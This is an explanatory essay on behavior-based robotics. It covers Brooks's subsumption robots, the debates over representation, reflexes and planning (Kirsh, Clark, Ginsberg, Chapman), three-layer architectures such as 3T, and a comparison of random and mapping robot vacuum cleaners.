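Brooks considers it important that these robots seem to have goals although their separate parts do not. For example, the control program for two toy cars named Tom and Jerry had one layer that attracted them to moving objects and a lower layer that stopped them when something was too close in front. Together, the layers made the cars follow people at a short distance, although neither layer specified a distance to keep from a person. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

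A more striking example is a camera-guided robot whose program combined two unreliable ways of processing images. One tracked a single blob in the image but often lost it. The other detected motion but produced many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. The program switched between them when one failed, and the robot steered to keep the chosen blob in the same place in the image. Brooks reports that it followed a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor, a gray notebook on a gray carpet and a pink plastic flamingo. To an observer, the robot appeared to be chasing an object, but nothing in its program represented an object that stays the same as it moves.

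This robot also gives some support to Brooks's argument that separate parts tend to fail separately. In a sense-plan-act robot, one bad measurement can enter the model and affect everything that depends on it. In this robot, the tracker could lose its blob without disabling the motion detector, which could then give the tracker a new one. The benefit depends on the two routines failing at different times, and both would fail if the lights went out.

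In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks concludes that "intelligence is in the eye of the observer". He means that intelligence cannot be located in one component, and that an observer judges it from the behavior of the whole robot in its surroundings. Brooks's robots, like Braitenberg's carts, support the second point, but they do not show that machines never contain purposes. Allen's top layer stored a target, so an observer who said that Allen was trying to reach the other side of the room would have been describing something inside the robot. An observer can often find out whether a robot has a stored target by interfering. If someone moves an obstacle, Allen still heads for the same spot, whereas Tom and Jerry chase whatever moves in front of them next.

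### The bee that is chasing me now

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, developed a different way to avoid detailed models. Their program Pengi played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The player controls the penguin, which can kill a bee by kicking a block into it.

A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as Bee-27, and keep a record of where it was. Each time it checked the screen, it would have to work out which bee was Bee-27. Brooks explains that Pengi instead used representations such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", which refers to whichever bee is chasing the penguin at that moment. This may not be the same bee as two minutes earlier, but the penguin has to escape either way.

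Agre and Chapman called such representations *deictic*, a term from linguistics for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the situation. With them, one rule about the bee that is chasing the player covers every bee, and the program does not have to maintain a list. Brooks says that such programs can run on networks of logic gates with a little timing circuitry. Adding rules mostly makes the network wider and adds few steps between sensing and acting, so it can still respond quickly.

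The method works when the program can tell everything relevant about an object from its present relation to the player. If one bee had to be hit twice but looked the same as the others after the first hit, the program would need to record which bee it had hit and keep track of it among the rest. Its role as the bee that is chasing the player would no longer be enough. Brooks and his colleagues thought robots could rely on roles in everyday life for a similar reason. In Brooks's view, most human activity is routine action in a fairly harmless world, where objects mostly stay available to be sensed again.

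### What Brooks actually rejected

Brooks cited Pengi's bee with approval even though it is clearly a representation of some kind, which seems odd given that his best-known paper is titled *Intelligence without Representation*. His statements elsewhere make his position clearer, though he did not always word it as carefully.

Brooks defines building a model as trying to create an internal representation of an external, objective reality. He rejects this, along with the assumption that a robot should describe its surroundings in human categories such as chairs and living rooms. But in the same paper he praises Toto, a robot from his laboratory that built maps. Each feature in those maps was a record that certain detectors had responded as the robot moved past, and Brooks was willing to call these records representations.

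Brooks also writes that a subsumption system "can certainly have state", meaning stored information, and does not have to be purely reactive. It should not have a central model of the world, a central place of control, or symbols for a reasoning program to manipulate, but each part of the network may keep the data it needs for its own behavior. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* recounts that Brooks later objected that his paper is "often criticized for advocating absolutely no representation". He had rejected traditional symbolic representations and explicit goals inside the machine, but had left room for partial models that serve particular behaviors.

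*Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes on the paper, takes Brooks to mean that representation is the wrong basis for building most of an intelligent system, but that it might still have a place in language, problem solving, reasoning and memory.

A critic can object that even Herbert's simplest signals are representations. The signal from the hand is on when something is between the fingers and off otherwise. If an internal signal represents whatever it reliably varies with, this one represents an object in the hand. On that definition, the robots had representations from the lowest layer up, and Brooks had only stopped using the word for them.

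According to Brooks, the messages on the wires of his networks are just small numbers, sometimes a single bit, and have no meaning of their own. Their meaning depends on how the engineer has designed both the module that sends them and the one that receives them. The beam signal in Herbert could equally well mean "there is something here" or "close the fingers", and nothing in the robot distinguishes the two. By contrast, several programs could read one of Shakey's statements about a box and use it for purposes its author had not foreseen.

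This answer shows that the beam signal is not a symbol in Shakey's sense, but the signal may still represent something in the broad sense, and Brooks himself used the word for Allen's repulsive forces. However, a definition that relies only on reliable variation would also count the metal strip in a thermostat as a representation, because it bends as the temperature changes. A critic who wins the argument on that definition has not shown that a robot needs anything like a map. The two sides are therefore largely disagreeing about a word, though they do disagree about robots when the question is whether a machine needs information that it can keep after an object is out of sight, or use for more than one task.

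In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), his reply to Brooks, David Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts, but argues that there is a limit to what a creature without them can do. The notes from the University at Buffalo contain a similar argument, that memory, reasoning and learning from being told something all require concepts, and therefore representations. Herbert, for example, could not be told to leave the cans in one particular office alone. Someone would have had to change its program.

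### From insects to people

Brooks expects his approach to cover "the whole story", including human intelligence, and not just simple creatures. He reports that some people suspected he was exaggerating on purpose and that he privately believed robots would need a mixture of reflexes and traditional reasoning. He replies that he means what he says, and that experiments will decide whether he is right.

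Brooks's main reason comes from the history of life. He notes that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Nearly all of evolutionary history thus went into developing creatures that move around, sense their surroundings and stay alive. He infers that these abilities are the hard part and that, once they exist, reasoning and language are fairly simple.

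Brooks considers the opposite interpretation, that progress sped up because evolution had found symbols, in which case engineers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He replies that robots based on symbols had performed worse than robots built from the bottom up. That was a fair point in 1990 about moving through a crowded laboratory, but it doesn't settle the question about reasoning, which the bottom-up robots had not attempted. The date an ability evolved is also a poor measure of its difficulty. An ability can arrive late because it is hard to evolve or because it is useful only to creatures that already have other abilities. And even if reasoning was a small addition to an animal that could already perceive and move, the addition might have been a world model.

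In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks answers people who dismissed his robots because there was something they could not do. He writes that it would be unfair to claim that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He also objects to testing robots on obscure puzzles that rarely arise in practice, since the extra machinery for solving them can make a robot less reliable at everything else. Traditional programs showed sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds, while his robots did simple tasks in complicated ones. Researchers could only hope that the traditional methods would extend to complicated worlds and that Brooks's would extend to more sophisticated tasks.

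Brooks admitted that carefully designing simple behaviors often produces useful results but does not guarantee them. One of the problems he listed as unsolved in 1990 was how to make more than about a dozen behavior-producing modules work together productively, although the robot Herbert already had more than 40.

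## The case that reflexes are not enough

Jonathan Connell, who wrote Herbert's 40 behaviors, also described their practical failures in an office. Other critics asked which kinds of task are impossible for any machine that responds only to what it can currently sense, and one tried to answer by counting.

### Herbert's weak points

Connell found that robots of this kind get stuck in loops as well as in local minima like the wall that stopped Allen. For example, a robot that follows walls by keeping them on its right will keep circling a free-standing row of filing cabinets. Each time it returns to where it started, it gets the same sensor readings, and it stores nothing that distinguishes one lap from the next. A timer or an occasional random turn will free it eventually, though it may later wander back to the cabinets.

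A blocked path causes more trouble. Herbert brought its cans home using a compass and proximity sensors. If someone shut a door on its usual route back, it might find another by chance but could not plan one, because it had no record of which rooms connect. Shakey had such a record, so it could reach the clock room through a third room.

Herbert also relied on physical cues that other activities could produce by accident. Its arm started searching when its wheels stopped turning. If the wheels stopped because a person had stepped in front of the robot, the arm might feel for a can that wasn't there. An engineer can add a condition to rule that out, but among 40 behaviors there are 1,560 possible ways for one to set off another, and a 41st behavior adds 80 more.

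Keeping the modules separate also deprived some of them of useful information. The laser system's depth image contained information about the can's location, but no wire carried it to the arm, so the arm had to find the can again with the sensors on its hand. Brooks raises a more general version of this problem in the 1990 list of unsolved problems, asking how such a robot should combine several sources of perceptual information when it does need to.

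Most of these faults look fixable. Connell had deliberately given Herbert very little memory, to see how far it could get. An extra wire or a stored bit might fix the accidental cue or the wasted measurement. The shut door is harder to fix, because the robot would need a record of how places connect and a way to use it to choose a route it had not taken before.

### When the situation does not settle what to do

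Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, tried to identify in general where the difficulty starts. He first gives a generous account of Brooks's theory, summing it up as the idea that "representation can be exchanged for control". On this account, if a creature looks in the right place at the right time, and the right activities switch on and off, it can behave as if it were choosing among many goals without predicting the results of any of them.

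One of Kirsh's examples is a person doing a jigsaw puzzle. At any moment several pieces could go in, so no fixed stimulus determines the next move. Yet whether a piece fits a gap depends only on the piece and the gap. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. The player also doesn't need to take in the whole shape of every piece. If five pieces look plausible, trying one in the gap can show which corner matters. Kirsh calls such behavior situation-determined, and describes jigsaws as perceptually hard but intellectually simple.

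He then lists activities in which he thinks the present situation leaves the choice open:

- dealing with other agents, when this means predicting what they will do
- preparing for events that are out of sensor range or still in the future
- using information that does not depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or a piece of advice
- solving problems such as how many sheets of paper a package needs, or how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit a new pot
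- creative activity, including much of language and music

When someone makes tea for guests, reflexes can handle the pouring and stirring. But the person first has to match the water, cups and biscuits to the number of guests, and then arrange the tray. The right place for the first plate depends on how many things are still to come, how well they stack, and how steady the load must be for the walk to the parlor, none of which can be determined by looking harder at the plate.

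Some examples on the list are stronger than others. Creative activity seems to be included because no stimulus triggers it, but behavior without a stimulus is easy to produce. Allen's Wander module, for example, produced headings that had nothing to do with its surroundings. A machine can also deal with other agents quite well by reacting to them, as Tom and Jerry did when they followed people. Prediction matters there only if the best move now depends on what the other agent will do next. Packing and preparation are much stronger examples because, unlike in a jigsaw, a move that looks fine now can make a later one impossible, and the robot's sensors may register nothing wrong at the time.

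Kirsh is concerned more with concepts than with planning. He takes having a concept to mean being able to pick out what several things have in common, to consider that other things might share it, and to combine the concept with others in ways that need not match anything present. He allows that a machine could have concepts without containing symbols an engineer could identify. He also denies that using concepts has to be slow, since a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

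He argues that concepts and other representations help a creature recognize the same object from different sides. Suppose a robot has gone down a dead end and needs to retrace its path. It passes each landmark from behind, so a stored snapshot of the view on the way in won't match. Many animals can tell by scent whether they have been somewhere, and people sometimes leave markers. Without such aids, the creature needs a record that does not depend on the direction it was facing.

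They also help it apply an old skill to a new object. A hand that finds soda cans by a red streak and a shiny circular surface cannot use those cues to find a coffee cup. Cans and cups share few of the small features that a detector responds to, and resemble each other mainly in a more abstract way, as small containers that one can lift. An engineer can add a layer for cups and another for jars, and may eventually notice what the layers have in common and redesign the grasping program, but then the engineer has made the generalization for the robot.

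On control, Kirsh imagines a household robot that has to balance many desires. A simple creature could open the refrigerator and act on whichever desire was strongest given what it saw. It would do badly at choosing between an unappetizing breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch, because the lunch is not in the refrigerator and its appeal depends on taste, comfort and diet together. He also describes a radio repairer who, when the standard fixes fail, uses knowledge of how a radio works to infer what might be wrong. A robot that falls back on simpler behavior after every failure can't do this, because the same symptom may need different repairs.

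Much of this argument rests on his difficulty in seeing how else a machine could manage. He admits that he has only intuitions about whether recalling organized memories takes too long for most actions. He also groups together abilities that can exist separately. A record of landmarks that works from any direction is a representation, but it doesn't have to predict anything. Choosing the lunch means comparing outcomes, which is planning in the strict sense. Someone who distrusts central symbolic models could accept that robots need both abilities and still doubt that a single system of concepts has to supply them.

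### Absent, possible and abstract things

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio introduced the term "representation-hungry", which is still used for problems that are hard to solve by reflex. These problems involve things that are absent, merely possible, or alike only in some abstract property. For example, a robot might have to fetch everything in a room that belongs to a visitor. The visitor's umbrella, laptop and sandwich share no color, shape or smell that the host's belongings lack, so no simple detector will pick them out.

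Some of these problems require representation more clearly than others. A machine can deal with something absent by storing a little about it, as Squirt did when it kept the direction of a noise that had stopped. A machine might respond to an abstract property by combining many cues, though people could then dispute whether its output counts as a representation. Possibilities that haven't happened are harder to handle this way. If a robot has to choose between two untried routes and nothing in view favors either, it needs something inside or outside it that represents where each would lead.

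Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, found the argument less compelling than he once had. He accepts that nobody can use the world as its own best model when the thing in question does not exist yet, but people often make something else to look at. Someone planning a barn door may draw it, lay a small stick on the drawing where a strut might go, then look and move the stick again. Clark calls the drawing and the stick a surrogate situation. It lets people use ordinary skills of looking and handling on things that are not there, without the time pressure that a tennis player faces when returning a serve.

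Using a stand-in is a skill in itself. Clark describes experiments in which Judy DeLoache and her coworkers let two- and three-year-olds watch someone hide a toy under the furniture in a model room, then told them that the real toy was in the same place in the real room. The children did better with a flat picture than with a scale model, and better with the model when it was behind glass. DeLoache suggests that the more a model invites handling, the harder it is for a child to use it as a symbol.

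Clark's examples weaken the assumption that thinking about absent things requires a full model inside the head. They still involve representation, since the stick stands for a strut. If the builder moves the stick to see whether the strut would block the latch, the builder is planning in the strict sense, with part of the model on the bench. Herbert could not have used the drawing, because nothing in its programs connected a drawing with a door.

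Philosophers are still arguing about this. As Facchin (2026) puts it, the representation-hungry challenge is that general conclusions against representation are premature, because their supporters have not yet explained thought about absent or abstract things without it. *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* reports that attempts to meet the challenge have failed to convince the people who pose it, and offers a way to defuse it instead. The challenge is fairly modest, since it allows that such an explanation may still be found. It also does little damage to Brooks's account of his own robots, whose targets were mostly in front of them.

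### A reaction for every situation

Even if the right action sometimes depends on the future, a machine could choose it without predicting the future. An engineer could work out the best action for every situation in advance and store the answers. The machine would then only have to look up the action for its current situation.

Storing a good move for every position is easy in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and a program with those moves can play well without looking ahead. Each of the nine squares can be blank, X or O, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations. Many of them cannot arise in a game, and many of the rest are rotations or mirror images of one another. *There's no I in AI* (2025) puts the number of distinct legal positions at 765.

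Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) proposed something similar for robots. A planning program starts from general descriptions of the robot's possible actions, much like Shakey's table, and works out beforehand what to do in each class of situation. This produces a *universal plan*, which covers every course of events instead of listing the steps for one expected course, as an ordinary plan does. The robot carries out whichever part fits what happens. If someone undoes its work, the robot takes the action stored for the resulting situation without stopping to replan.

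In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that a plan covering every possible situation would usually be far too big. In a world of stacked blocks, the number of situations grows quickly as blocks are added. Three labeled blocks can already be arranged in 13 ways: six with all three in one stack, six with two stacked and the third beside them, and one with all three on the table.

To count the ways *n* blocks can be arranged in stacks on a table, we can line them up in one of *n*! orders and cut the line into *k* stacks at *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 gaps. We then divide by *k*!, because the stacks' positions on the table don't matter, and sum over every possible *k*.

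| Blocks | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 7 | 37,633 |
| 9 | 4,596,553 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |

Ginsberg's example used nine blocks, which the robot had to stack to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan needs an action for each of the 4.6 million possible arrangements of the blocks.

However, it does not have to list them one by one, because an electronic circuit can treat many situations alike. Ginsberg therefore counted circuits. Suppose a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the robot only has to decide whether to act. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and a plan can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. A circuit of *g* gates has two inputs per gate, and each gate is one of 16 types. Each gate input, like the circuit's final output, comes from one of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. That allows at most 16^g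 × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits.

If there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. For there to be as many circuits as plans, the number of gates, *g*, has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of sensors. This takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40.

The counting is correct, but it applies to a plan picked at random. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would rule out vision, because an image has so many pixels, and business data processing, because a firm has so many records. Both are possible because the tasks have structure that a program can exploit. Ginsberg had anticipated this reply, and agreed that a useful plan might happen to be compact, but said that Schoppers still had to show that the plans robots need are compact.

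### How Blockhead copies a stack

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described their program, which played a penguin game, as engaging in "apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. Ginsberg counted it as an approximate universal plan, so Chapman had his own program to defend. He answered by writing another program, Blockhead, which he says took him a day. It solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack he gives it.

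Blockhead has a simulated visual system and a control circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets information about the scene only through a few markers, which are movable pointers to places in the image. It can find out whether a marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, what label the block has, and whether two markers are in the same place. It copies a stack like this:

1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
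2. It searches for a block with the same label and puts a second marker on it.
3. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of the pile. If another block is on top, it puts that block on the table and checks again.
4. When the block it needs is clear, it adds the block to the new stack. It then moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the process until that marker reaches empty space.

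Chapman shows Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks and says that it acts correctly in all of their more than 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. Its circuit can be small because most differences between arrangements don't matter. When Blockhead digs out a block, it makes no difference which blocks are on top, since they all go on the table. A program that gave every block a name would distinguish a huge number of situations that call for the same action.

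Universal plans can save space in a similar way. Schoppers's later *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* reports that their size grows only as *N*³ in a world of *N* blocks, because their rules use variables that can refer to a different block each time. Going from ten blocks to twenty would make such a plan about eight times as large but multiply the number of possible arrangements by several trillion.

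So Ginsberg chose a poor example, although Blockhead's 152 gates do not include its visual system, which reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already objected to a solution by Nilsson that depended on special sensors to report how much of "fruitcake" was complete and which block to move first. Chapman's markers are much less tailored to the task than those sensors. They also store information between steps, so Chapman insists that Pengi, which uses the same method, is not a purely reactive program.

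The task also never requires Blockhead to look ahead, because the table always has room and putting a block there does no lasting harm. The fruitcake problem is like a jigsaw in this respect. If the table had room for only a few stacks, clearing one block could bury another that Blockhead would need next. Its routine has no step for comparing places to put the unwanted block.

Ginsberg's other examples are more convincing. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders around knocking blocks over, which seems a good reason to store reactions in advance. Ginsberg points out that a person who had put the same block back several times would try something else. The person might carry both blocks at once, move the second block first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Similarly, a chess player can plan a winning line that starts with an attack on the queen without working out what to do if the opponent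 lets the queen be captured. A universal plan has to contain an answer to every reply, and moving one piece by one square may change the answer completely.

The disagreement was narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended stored reactions as a way to save time by using more memory. Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to all reasonably likely situations. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. Chapman admitted that Pengi could not recognize some new situations and did not improve with practice, and that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

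### The designer's foresight

Even if a table of reactions fits in memory, someone or something has to work out what goes in it. A person recording a good move in noughts and crosses considers what the opponent could do next. The program that builds a universal plan uses descriptions of what each action will change, which amount to a world model in the strict sense. Once the table is complete, the robot can run without the model, and its actions take the future into account although nothing in the robot predicts it.

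Kirsh raises the same suspicion about layered robots. If one kind of failure needs different repairs in different circumstances, a robot made of finite state machines would need an enormous number of states to cover them all. He doubts that anyone but a designer "who used concepts and compiled his answer" could produce those states systematically.

Herbert's programs depended on several facts of this sort. The object finder searched for the shape of a soda can. The grasping reflex and the cue that started the arm relied on cans being where the robot stopped and reached, and the compass could help the robot get home only in a building where heading in the right direction led to the right place. Connell could rely on these facts because he knew the offices, but Herbert had no way to look them up or revise them. If everyone in the building had switched to square cartons, Herbert would have kept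 looking for cans until Connell changed the program.

Herbert's successes therefore show that a robot can collect cans without consulting a description of offices as it works, but not that someone could have designed it without knowing about offices. Still, good reflexes don't always require such knowledge. Natural selection produces them without predicting anything, because creatures with worse reflexes leave fewer descendants, and an engineer can tune a robot by trial and error without understanding why the final settings work. Both processes rely on many past failures instead of prediction. However the reflexes were produced, they will keep working only while new situations resemble the ones that shaped them.

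### Puzzles and elephants

Brooks often heard objections like these after his talks. People bet him that some change to the surroundings would make a robot do the wrong thing, or named a task that they said his approach could never extend to. He called this taste for obscure puzzles "puzzlitis", and thought such puzzles were an unfair way to compare robots with reasoning programs. Programmers give a reasoning program its facts in a convenient notation, while a robot has to get them through its sensors, so many of its failures on puzzles are failures of perception.

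This is a reasonable answer to the fruitcake problem, and to anyone who would dismiss Herbert because a prankster could fool it. It doesn't help with a shut door, because people shut office doors every day, and they also wrap packages and have guests to tea. Better perception would not be enough either. Even a robot with perfect sensors could not tell from the door in front of it which other door led home.

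Brooks defends his robots by pointing out that elephants do not play chess and that nobody criticizes medical expert systems for failing to climb mountains. But finding another way around an obstacle is a much simpler skill than chess or mountaineering, and even some spiders have it. Brooks also expected to explain human intelligence, and he acknowledges the tension between that ambition and his defense. He replies that the advocates of symbols make an equally large claim and work toward it step by step, so he should be free to do the same. It is fair to ask for that time, but his reply gives no reason to think that more layers of the same kind will be enough.

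The objections that his replies do not answer require fairly specific additions, such as a record of how places connect or a way to compare outcomes before acting. Neither addition depends on the complete central description of the world that Brooks had attacked. By 1989 many researchers were proposing to keep the reflexes and add a conventional planner for the cases that reflexes could not handle. Chapman thought this would combine the worst features of both, because planning took so much computation and reactive systems were so shortsighted.

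## The case for combining reflexes with a planner

The design that Chapman disliked had two parts, reflexes and a planner. Around 1990, three groups working more or less independently built robots with a third part between the two. This middle part runs routine procedures and monitors their progress, so the planner makes fewer and larger decisions. Gat, Peter Bonasso's group, and Connell, who had programmed Herbert, each designed one of these systems.

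### Why builders left pure subsumption

Gat suggests that no subsumption robot surpassed Herbert because the architecture gave engineers no way to manage complexity. He quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who reported on their experiments with subsumption in 1991. Brooks had intended each finished layer to stay unchanged, but Hartley and Pipitone found that they could not design layers independently, because upper layers work by interfering with the internal workings of lower ones. Even a small change to a low layer or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

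In Allen, for example, layer 2 steers by blocking the random headings that travel along a wire between two modules of layer 1. If an engineer rewrote layer 1 without that wire, layer 2 could no longer steer, even though its own design had not changed.

Brooks advised letting behaviors coordinate through the world, as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. They also sometimes found the ranking of layers artificial, and came across cases where a low layer should have overridden a higher one.

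A robot called Tooth, finished in the summer of 1989, kept the layers, but its higher layers gave input or advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their results. This lets an engineer rewrite the inside of a lower layer as long as it still accepts the same kind of advice. Tooth measured 30 by 20 centimeters and ran on two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon.

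A year later, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the same method outdoors on Rocky III, a prototype planetary rover. Gat, Desai and colleagues (1994) point out in *Behavior control for robotic exploration of planetary surfaces* that radio signals take too long to reach another planet for a person to steer a rover directly, so the robot had to complete its task alone. It drove dozens of meters, found a patch of soft soil, scooped some up, returned to a mock lander and put the soil in a box. *Rocky Micro-Rovers*, from the KISS Institute for Practical Robotics, reports that it completed dozens of these missions and dozens of indoor demonstrations.

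Gat, who worked on Rocky III, reports that Rocky III and Tooth ran many dozens of trials without failing. He concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the new way of connecting layers. Still, Rocky III and Tooth repeatedly completed a whole fetching task with very little computation.

Neither was taskable. Anyone who wanted Rocky III to visit two sites in a particular order would have had to rewrite its control program.

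### Controller, sequencer, deliberator

The three-part designs were meant to fix this defect. Gat calls the parts the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator, and he divides the work among them by what each needs to store. The cycle times below come from *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, where Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) give them for their own version, 3T.

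| Part | What it stores | What it does | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | As little as possible | Links sensors to motors, for example to follow a wall | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Switches the controller's behaviors on and off | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Predictions of the future | Searches for plans | Seconds to tens of seconds |

The controller is reactive and has a library of behaviors. Under Gat's rules, each pass through its program has to finish within a short, fixed time, and most of what it stores should soon expire so that a mistaken record can do only limited harm. Each behavior should also detect its own failures. Any wall follower will sometimes lose the wall, but an engineer can build it to detect the loss and signal it to the rest of the system. Allen had no such failure detection and could not distinguish arriving from getting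 stuck.

The sequencer holds procedures for routine jobs, with alternatives for different circumstances. In an example from 3T, a robot docking with a spacecraft attaches itself with a magnet if the hull contains iron and with a gripper if it doesn't. A universal plan also covers many circumstances, but Gat sees two drawbacks. A robot often can't determine what situation it is in, and a universal plan ignores what the robot has already done, which may be useful evidence. The sequencer can use that history. It usually doesn't search through possible futures, because the situation might change before it finished.

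The deliberator searches, and the robot may switch behaviors several times before the search produces an answer. Builders differed over whether the deliberator or the sequencer should be in charge. In 3T, the deliberator passes plans down to the sequencer. In Gat's own system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer calls the deliberator when it needs the result of a search.

Alfred, another robot that Gat describes, shows how useful a little memory can be, and also that the parts are not sharply separated. It followed walls with a sonar pointing sideways. If it turned too far toward the wall, the sound glanced off and the reading jumped, as if the wall were far away. With no memory, the robot would have turned even more sharply toward the wall to close the gap. Alfred's program rejected any reading much greater than the last known distance and turned the robot back to the heading it had when the last good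 reading arrived. An open doorway causes the same jump, so the stored distance could be out of date. Alfred therefore stopped if it traveled more than two meters without a good reading.

Alfred's controller stored this memory of the wall, although Gat generally assigns memory to the sequencer. He makes an exception for records used to filter a noisy sensor's readings.

### A blocked hallway

A 3T robot at the MITRE Corporation traveled through an office building, using sonar to avoid obstacles and a laser scanner to read bar-coded tags that served as landmarks. A trip to the elevator went through the three parts like this:

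1. The deliberator plans a route out of the room, through the door and down the hall.
2. The sequencer takes the next step of the route and switches on the behaviors for following a hall and avoiding obstacles. It also switches on monitors, small programs that send a signal when a particular event occurs, such as reaching the end of the hall or finding it blocked.
3. The controller drives the robot along the hall, steering around whatever the sonar detects.
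4. If something closes off the hall, steering can't solve the problem, and a monitor signals the blockage to the sequencer.
5. The deliberator looks for another route and checks that the robot can still meet its deadlines. If the detour would take too long, the robot gives up the trip and returns to report failure.

Shakey could also find another route, but its planner had to specify more of the journey. Bonasso and colleagues' planner works only with broad actions, each covering many movements, so it has far fewer possibilities to search.

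Many failures don't require a new plan. Bonasso and colleagues also simulated a space station repair robot and let users break things while it worked. The robot discovered that an attachment point was faulty only when it tried to attach. The sequencer then chose another point from a list and moved the robot there. If an arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other one. These repairs caused delays, and the planner adjusted the later tasks. Sometimes the new attachment point also suited the next job, so the planner dropped the move between jobs. After enough failures, the planner abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock. The group later ran essentially the same planner and procedures on a real pair of robot arms.

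### How much the planner added

Bonasso and colleagues describe what their robots did but give no results for the same robot with its planner switched off. Comparing jobs that needed the planner with jobs that did not gives some idea of its contribution.

Alfred entered one event of each kind at a robot contest in 1993. In one, it had to leave a furnished office through a door that could be in any of three places, then cross an area full of boxes. It wandered for a minute to work out its position, then tried each door location in turn, moving on when a time limit ran out. Alfred came second using this method, which required a record of the doors it had tried but no planning.

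In the other event, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It received a complete map of the maze but not its starting location. Alfred followed a wall and recorded its turns until the deliberator could match the sequence to only one place on the map. Alfred then searched the possible locations of the coffeepot and planned a path to the destination. It was the only robot to finish, though someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor for one.

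The deliberator tried every possibility, which was practical in a small maze. Gat calls its methods "trivial and uninteresting" and considers this a strength of the design. The search could be simple because the sequencer and controller handled everything that happened along the way.

Two of the four kinds of project that Bonasso and colleagues describe did not use the planner. One robot searched for people by shirt color for 30 or 40 minutes at a time, while its sequencer recorded where it had already looked. Another, Chip, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials, using a module that recorded which parts of the floor it had cleaned and where it had seen more trash. Both robots relied mainly on routines and memory, though an observer could easily have thought they were planning. Prediction became useful when the usual way was blocked or when a robot had to choose among places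 it could not sense.

Gat concludes that researchers had argued over two extreme positions. Planning turned out to be insufficient for intelligent behavior in a robot, but that doesn't make it unnecessary. He bases the three-way split on experience with robots rather than theory, and he says it depends on how slow planners are compared with changes in the world. If a planner were fast enough, the controller could contain it.

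### Vacuum cleaners with and without a map

Robot vacuum cleaners allow a more direct comparison, because companies have sold them both with and without a map. iRobot launched its first Roomba in September 2002. Joe Jones, one of its inventors, had worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and used the behavior-based approach. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) explains that the program needed at least two behaviors. Cruise always drives the robot forward, and Escape turns it away from whatever its bumper has hit. If both send commands at once, Escape takes priority. Jones says people who describe what a Roomba is thinking invariably imagine intentions and intricate plans.

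The full job took a few more behaviors, which Jones and Mass (2016) describe in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent that goes back to a 2002 application. The robot spirals outward over open floor, follows walls for a while, and otherwise bounces from obstacle to obstacle. Their preferred version has 256 bytes of working memory. The robot stores the average distance between bumps, a rough measure of how large or cluttered the room is, and uses it to help set how far to follow a wall. This average reflects past bumps but doesn't record where the robot is.

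Jones says that adding a system to sense the robot's position would have raised its cost by more than $1,000 at the time. A cheaper method was to estimate position by adding up the wheels' rotations, as Allen's Integrate module did. Jones and Mass rejected this because wheels slip and the errors build up over a long run. A robot that relies on a faulty record of where it has been can leave the same patches dirty however long it runs, while one that moves at random will reach them given enough time.

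However, Jones and Mass estimate that a random robot has to run about five times as long as a systematic one with the same speed and cleaning width before we can be confident that it has covered 98 percent of an empty room. Furniture makes the problem worse by dividing the room into compartments, and the battery may run out before the robot has spent much time in the distant ones.

In *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, Vaussard, Fink and colleagues measured the difference by testing seven models in a mock two-room apartment of 15.5 square meters. They ran each model between five and eleven times under an overhead camera. Three models, including the Roomba 770, moved more or less at random. The other four, from other makers, built maps, three with a camera pointed at the ceiling and one with a laser scanner.

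The slowest mapping robot was three times as fast, on average, as the random ones. Mapping also used little power, 1.9 watts out of about 30 in the laser-guided robot, and it saved enough time that the mapping robots used less energy per square meter. The random robots had no reliable way to measure how much floor they had covered, so they usually kept running long after they had stopped reaching new areas.

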